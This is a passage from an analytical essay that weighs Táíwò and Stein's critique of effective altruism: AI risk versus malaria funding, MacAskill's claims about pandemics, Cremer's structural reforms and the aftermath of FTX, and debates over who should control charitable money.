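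The break-even calculation is therefore mainly useful for showing what you would have to believe, and can't settle whether you should believe it. Donors who fund AI work have to rely heavily on the judgement of the people who recommend it, so it matters how good that judgement has been.

### Crypto fraud, the "robot apocalypse" and pandemics

Crypto fraud was surely more likely than a "robot apocalypse", as Táíwò and Stein say, but priorities should also depend on the size of the possible loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $8 billion is an expected loss of $800 million, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. Working harder on the less likely danger would make sense, provided the work helps.

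The remark is more plausible as a doubt about whether people who missed a risk in their own movement can judge remote ones. Carmichael quotes a critic who warned that if Bankman-Fried ever became involved in an ethical or legal scandal, the movement would "inevitably be damaged as well". So somebody had foreseen the danger, and preparing for it would have cost very little compared with research on AI, although this is only one failure.

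Stein offers better evidence in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book that he finished after FTX collapsed. MacAskill presents longtermists as ahead of others on pandemics. He writes that Open Philanthropy was one of the few organisations in the world to fund preparedness before COVID, that it made its first grant in 2015, and that it has since given more than $100 million. Stein, who has postgraduate training in public health, says this is wrong in several ways.

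Scholars were warning of a severe respiratory pandemic by the mid-1990s. In a speech in November 2005, President Bush set out $7 billion for preparedness, 70 times what MacAskill credits to Open Philanthropy. In 2017, the year MacAskill says he raised the issue, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations began work on vaccines with $460 million. Stein says MacAskill's chapters on climate change and AI have similar faults and calls the general attitude "epistemic hubris".

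Stein is right on his main point, that a funder that started in 2015 wasn't one of the few in the world. But his review also exaggerates. He says longtermists were three decades behind the experts, but by his own dates they were about two decades behind. He also compares Open Philanthropy's $100 million with the whole budget of the World Health Organization, most of which has nothing to do with pandemics. MacAskill's claim would be easier to defend if he had limited it to private donors who worry about the very worst outbreaks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's pandemic work, told Inside Philanthropy that few funders make these outbreaks a priority.

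The review shows that MacAskill oversold longtermists' foresight, which is a good reason to check his claims about AI with people who know the field. But it doesn't show that longtermists chose badly. They were late to worry about pandemics, but they did so before COVID. If anything, they may have put too little money into the danger that experts agreed on. In 2021, with COVID still spreading, Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on biosecurity, less than a third of what it spent on AI.

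The review is also hard to reconcile with the article's praise for the movement's work on pandemics. Perhaps Stein would say that effective altruists were ahead of most charities on pandemics but behind most experts, which is consistent and probably true. He is kinder to MacAskill in the review than in the article, saying that MacAskill has done "an enormous amount of good" and encouraging people to read him.

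### Táíwò's "perspective of the ancestor"

Táíwò cares about the long-run future himself. At the end of *Reconsidering Reparations*, he draws on his Yoruba heritage to recommend "the moral perspective of the ancestor", which means thinking of yourself as someone later generations will descend from. He discusses the idea in *Assuming the Perspective of the Ancestor* (Schwartz 2022), an interview from six months before the Guardian article. An ancestor can do a share of the work without living to see it finished.

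Táíwò says part of him looks at the world like someone betting on a horse race and finds the odds depressing. Thinking of himself as a future ancestor reminds him that he is taking part in the race, so his job isn't only to estimate the odds. He is happy to call this attitude hope, or "resolve".

Táíwò is arguably a longtermist by MacAskill's modest definition, since he wants people to build institutions that will outlast them and thinks about climate change and justice on a scale of centuries. He is not unusual in caring about the future without accepting effective altruism. MIT Technology Review cites the Native American "seventh generation principle", according to which people should consider both those who came before them and those who will come after.

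Táíwò and MacAskill differ most on who should bring about change. Both use the abolition of slavery to show that the world can change a great deal. MacAskill treats it as an example of moral progress that we should continue and protect. Táíwò emphasises the enslaved people who brought it about, through the revolution in Haiti, revolts in Brazil and what he calls a general strike in the American South. He puts his hopes in unions, food networks and other things that ordinary people build together, so a philosophy that mostly advises donors and talented graduates is unlikely to appeal to him.

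But the ancestor's perspective doesn't help much with the choice between malaria and AI. People can have the resolve to keep working and still not know what to work on. An organiser with one free year has to compare causes just as a foundation with $80 million does, and needs at least a rough idea of which work is likely to help more.

### The comparison in late 2026

The phrase "robot apocalypse" has aged badly, as AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety the same year. The subject is now much harder to dismiss as a billionaire's hobby, but experts who agree that the danger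 is serious may still have no idea how much a given grant reduces it.

Malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, about as many as when Táíwò and Stein wrote. Open Philanthropy has kept funding global health, but with less money than it planned. Berger had tentatively promised GiveWell's recommendations $500 million for 2022, and Chappell puts the actual amount at $350 million. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first reported that AI was displacing global health in the movement's budget. After adding more data, its author no longer endorsed some of the early conclusions and found that GiveWell was maintaining its funding, though not growing as fast as the movement's funding overall.

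Open Philanthropy recommended $22 million for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets in June 2024 (Good Ventures, *Against Malaria Foundation*), and GiveWell followed in December with $96 million for nets in four African countries (Clark 2025, *Against Malaria Foundation*). But governments pay for most of the system that these charities supplement. In two of the Nigerian states that GiveWell's grant covers, Akwa Ibom and Bauchi, the American government's malaria programme had been paying for nets. The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. If other governments don't fill the gaps, an extra dollar for nets may save more lives now than it did in 2021, when GiveWell was struggling to find enough good uses for its money.

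## Who should control charitable money

Táíwò and Stein say the movement has largely ignored "structural reforms," which they describe in a single sentence. They write that some of these reforms echo wider calls for participatory funding, where the people a charity affects control it democratically.

Táíwò and Stein credit former effective altruists without naming any, but they probably had in mind Carla Zoe Cremer, a student at Oxford who had sent funders a list headed "EA Structural Reforms". That description doesn't quite fit her, since she says she was briefly taken with the movement but always refused the label "effective altruist".

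Different reforms can make a charity answer to different people. It already answers to its donors, who can stop giving. Votes might make it answer to the movement's members, and regulators or journalists might make it answer to the public. A charity could answer to all three groups without answering to the people its work affects. Participatory funding would make it answer to them.

### What Cremer and Kemp proposed

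Cremer wrote her best-known criticism, *Democratising Risk* (2021), with Luke Kemp, who studies threats to human survival at Cambridge. They argue that a small and rather uniform group of scholars shouldn't decide which risks humanity takes. They want citizens to weigh the arguments in deliberative assemblies and then vote on whether to approve policies for reducing those risks.

Táíwò and Stein argue partly that everyone has a stake in human survival, so anyone who wants to exclude people from decisions about it needs a very good reason. They also think that larger and more varied groups make better decisions. They cite models by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers beats a group of individually better but similar ones. These models support their view less than they seem to, because everyone in them has the same goal and recognises a better answer when someone finds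 it. People who disagree about whether to fund malaria nets or AI research often don't share a goal or recognise the same answer as better.

Cremer and Kemp's argument that democracy limits harm is stronger. Ordinary citizens are very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for slightly better odds of a glorious far future. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines, presumably because hungry people can vote. But democracy protects only people who can vote, and Nigerians could not vote against the elected American government that dismantled USAID in 2025.

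Cremer's list for funders, *EA Structural Reforms*, is more practical and deals with the movement's own organisations.

| Cremer's proposal | Who would gain a check or a say |
|---|---|
| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | Staff and the public |
| Published funding sources and conflicts of interest | The public |
| Half as much reliance on effective altruist money within five years | Outside donors |
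| Collective funding decisions within five years, after small trials | Mostly members, with experts |
| A yearly vote on members' worries, with a promise to address the top ones | Members |
| A "counter foundation" to investigate the movement | The public |

Cremer was sure of every proposal on her list except the counter foundation, which she only wanted someone to study. She would let people from outside the movement join some funding decisions, but she doesn't give a vote to the families who receive bed nets, so her list only slightly resembles participatory funding. The assemblies come closer, because a global catastrophe would affect everyone who might serve in one.

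### How the movement's leaders responded

Cremer (2023) recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that some effective altruists tried to stop the paper, fearing it would cost research institutes their donations. She also received about a dozen private messages from people who thanked her or admitted that they had been afraid to speak. She and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, but even an unfounded fear can keep critics quiet. MacAskill soon wrote online that he was sorry about Cremer and Kemp's experience and wanted to fund in-depth criticism.

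Cremer had other reasons to want more openness. In 2019 someone leaked her the Centre for Effective Altruism's draft scheme for scoring people who came to its conferences. It gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those working on AI or at the movement's own organisations. The person who started the scheme told her the centre had dropped it and agreed that the community should know about it, but she says nobody ever told its members.

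In February 2022, Carla Zoe Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for her reforms. Writing on the movement's forum as CarlaZoeC, she says she followed up with steps for testing collective grantmaking and offered to advise whoever ran the tests. MacAskill said he was busy and would forward this to his team, but she never heard from them.

She doesn't blame MacAskill alone, and her proposals were easy to put aside because her list gave almost no reasons for them. She said she would write the reasons out only if someone showed her that it was worth her time. Still, effective altruists pride themselves on testing ideas, and they could have paid for one small trial.

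Defenders of effective altruism point to a 2022 contest that awarded $120,000 for criticism of it. Few movements pay for criticism, so the contest is decent evidence that the leaders didn't want critics to keep quiet. But nobody had to act on the winning essays. Cremer complains that effective altruists congratulated themselves on the contest, left 253 comments on her paper with Kemp and changed nothing that mattered. She makes an exception for the FTX Future Fund's regranting, which she thought was great, although as far as she knew nobody had measured how well it worked.

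"Largely ignored" was therefore a fair description of what the leaders had done by November 2022, though not of how much they had discussed.

### Early warnings, and what changed after FTX

Cremer met Bankman-Fried in 2018, after a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency to raise money for the movement. She went to Oxford for an interview with Alameda, where all the candidates were effective altruists, and remembers "strange vibes" from him and his team. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, cites a Semafor report that a group of effective altruists debated his ethics in 2018. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* quotes Rebecca Kagan, a former board member of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. She alleges that some leaders ignored warning signs and promoted him as a good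 person.

FTX didn't exist in 2018, so nobody could have warned then that its customers were at risk. But doubts about Bankman-Fried's ethics were a good reason not to vouch for him, and MacAskill later vouched for him to Musk.

Whistleblower protection might have encouraged the doubters to speak up. One sceptic on the forum objected that British and EU law already protects people who report fraud, perhaps better than a charity's own policy could. That is true for someone with evidence of a crime, but the law doesn't much help someone who merely distrusts a donor and whose salary depends on him. Another member suggested, more usefully, that a funder promise to pay whistleblowers who lose their jobs until they find new ones.

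After FTX failed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to Bankman-Fried. Robinson (2023) says in *EV updates* that the lawyers held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the investigation and had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor, confirmed this.

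That is reassuring about the crime but doesn't show whether anyone ignored warnings. Effective Ventures kept the other findings private to protect confidences and legal privilege. Kagan, who resigned over the leadership's conduct before and after the collapse, writes in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that the investigation was narrow and mainly concerned the charity's legal risk.

Regulators and creditors could demand more than members could. Lempel (2023) announced in *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened a statutory inquiry. That December, Robinson reported that the British and American arms of Effective Ventures had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate a combined $26,786,503. By October 2024, both arms had new chief executives and had changed their boards, according to *Reflections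 and lessons from Effective Ventures*. All this made the charity more answerable to the law. But a charity regulator mostly checks that trustees look after the money properly, and wouldn't tell them to buy bed nets instead of funding AI research.

The movement's own attempt at reform was small. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise (2023) reports that she interviewed about 20 people in six countries. The project, which she did mainly with Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald, took about two person-months, mostly hers. They found few reforms that were clearly good, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm. They produced guides on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. They also suggested a permanent team to investigate misconduct and check how donors make their money, but they didn't have the capacity to set one up.

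Wise worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Donald at Open Philanthropy, so they were badly placed to investigate the most powerful people in the movement. A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* raised this worry about Wise's team, and the reformers partly shared it. In their list of ideas, they warned that nobody should expect a team to police its own bosses or main funders. Gooen added that a full inquiry into FTX would probably need Open Philanthropy's money, which might discourage it from revealing Open Philanthropy's own mistakes. Gooen, who was trying to fix the problem, was making a complaint very similar to Táíwò and Stein's.

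Vetting might stop the next fraudulent donor, but it leaves honest donors with as much power as before. Coefficient Giving sought more funders in 2025, which spread control a little further among people with money. None of these changes gave control to the people the grants affect.

### Whether unchecked power is wrong when donors use it well

In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, Gwilym David Blunt argues that it matters a great deal who controls charitable money, even if the money mostly does good. Blunt is a republican in the philosophical sense, meaning he objects to anyone having uncontrolled power over others, however kindly they use it.

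Blunt imagines a billionaire who offers you a much better life if you become his slave, and who promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would still refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's whims is only a privilege. He makes the same objection to the Gates Foundation, which spends about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as Australia spends on foreign aid. He accepts that the foundation does good work and plans further ahead than governments, but he still wants checks on its power, even if they make the foundation less effective.

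The story shows that power can be wrong before anyone abuses it. But slavery is an extreme case, because a slave can't leave and the master controls everything. A family can refuse a free bed net and be no worse off. Donors have the kind of power Blunt fears when people can't avoid the effects of their decisions, for example when a foundation sets a poor country's health policy or pays for the research behind a new law. So his argument applies better to Gates, or to a think tank that shapes AI policy, than to a charity that hands out nets.

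Blunt also doesn't say how much good he would give up. Suppose a fairer way of deciding had used 10% of the $22 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for nets in 2024. At about $5,200 per life saved, GiveWell's estimate for its malaria spending in 2021, about 420 fewer people would have been saved. Parents in a malarial region might well prefer the nets to a say in the decision. A charity could ask them, which would itself be a cheap way to let them participate.

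### Cash, bed nets and people not yet born

In the forum discussion of the article, one commenter disliked being told to "change course" without a discussion of how. Another replied that people should point out problems even if they can't solve them. Cremer has a stronger argument for this: effective altruists say they assess risks on behalf of all humanity, so anyone may ask how they choose the people who decide. She is right, but Táíwò and Stein name a remedy, so it's reasonable to ask how it would work.

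Cash transfers already give recipients some control. A family that receives money from GiveDirectly can spend it on a roof, a cow or school fees without having to persuade a foundation. But donors still decide which villages get money, how much, and when to stop, so even the programme that Táíwò and Stein praise falls well short of the democracy they want.

With bed nets, outsiders choose both the product and the place. They have some good reason to, because a treated net kills mosquitoes that might have bitten the neighbours, so a family that thinks only of itself may value a net too little. However, residents know more than outsiders about how people use the nets and when the old ones wear out. Letting residents help plan a distribution would be sensible and probably cheap.

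It would be much harder to let residents choose which places get nets. People in the Nigerian state of Akwa Ibom would presumably vote for nets in Akwa Ibom, but people in a Congolese province that got none have just as much at stake. Chappell discusses a similar problem, though in writing about priorities rather than participatory funding. The head of Oxfam GB defended paying for schools in South Sudan, where they cost more, because leaving would abandon the children there. Chappell supposes that the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, so choosing South Sudan would abandon 900 more children than choosing Bangladesh. A charity that lets only its current recipients vote is likely to make this mistake repeatedly, because the children it could have helped elsewhere have no vote.

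People who don't exist yet can't vote, so somebody has to speak for them. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would do this better than a few experts. They note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies, including laws against ecocide, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But people alive now have their own reasons to fear nuclear war and a hotter climate. They are less reliable representatives when a policy would burden them and benefit only later generations.

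Assemblies would probably be better at blocking dangerous policies than at choosing grants. Cremer and Kemp worry, for instance, that fear of extinction could justify mass surveillance, and citizens don't need to know much about AI to judge whether they would accept that. Comparing 50 research proposals takes more expertise. Cremer accepts that democratising everything would create bureaucracy, and her list gives experts a place in every funding decision.

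### Crary's case against the method

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, thinks the problem goes deeper than governance. She doesn't cite Táíwò and Stein, but she discusses a similar critique from journalists, who said longtermists enriched their movement by indulging donors' fantasies and not asking where the money came from. She calls this critique correct as far as it goes but "desperately incomplete".

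Crary thinks effective altruism's main fault is its method of trying to compare the good that different actions do from a detached point of view. She argues that nobody can understand racism, or the dispossession of Indigenous people, from that point of view, because you have to know the history of the institutions that cause the harm. The method therefore favours measurable help within the existing economy over movements that want to change it. If she is right, even a perfectly democratic foundation would make bad choices using this method.

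Chappell answers a version of this argument that Crary published with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. He says that if the evidence suggests that fighting for systemic change does more good than the alternatives, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He also asks why nobody could even roughly estimate the harm of racism when people try to estimate the harm of human extinction.

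This is a good defence of the principle, but it assumes that the relevant evidence reaches the people who decide. A grantmaker in San Francisco may never hear about an injustice that is obvious to the people living with it. Giving those people a say would then help, so Crary's criticism may support participatory funding more than she suggests.

Crary now concentrates on AI companies. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a lecture she gave in Delft in April, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism helps these companies present their work as philanthropy and play down the harm it does. She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect university research in the humanities and social sciences. She also doubts that language models will become agents. That doubt was already hard to maintain when she spoke, but her proposals don't depend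 on it.

Both proposals would reduce donors' power in public life, but neither would give a malaria patient a say in how a charity spends its money. If applied strictly, the ban on private money in education would also have stopped Open Philanthropy from giving $38.9 million to the security think tank at Georgetown, and governments or universities would have had to pay for that research or do without it.
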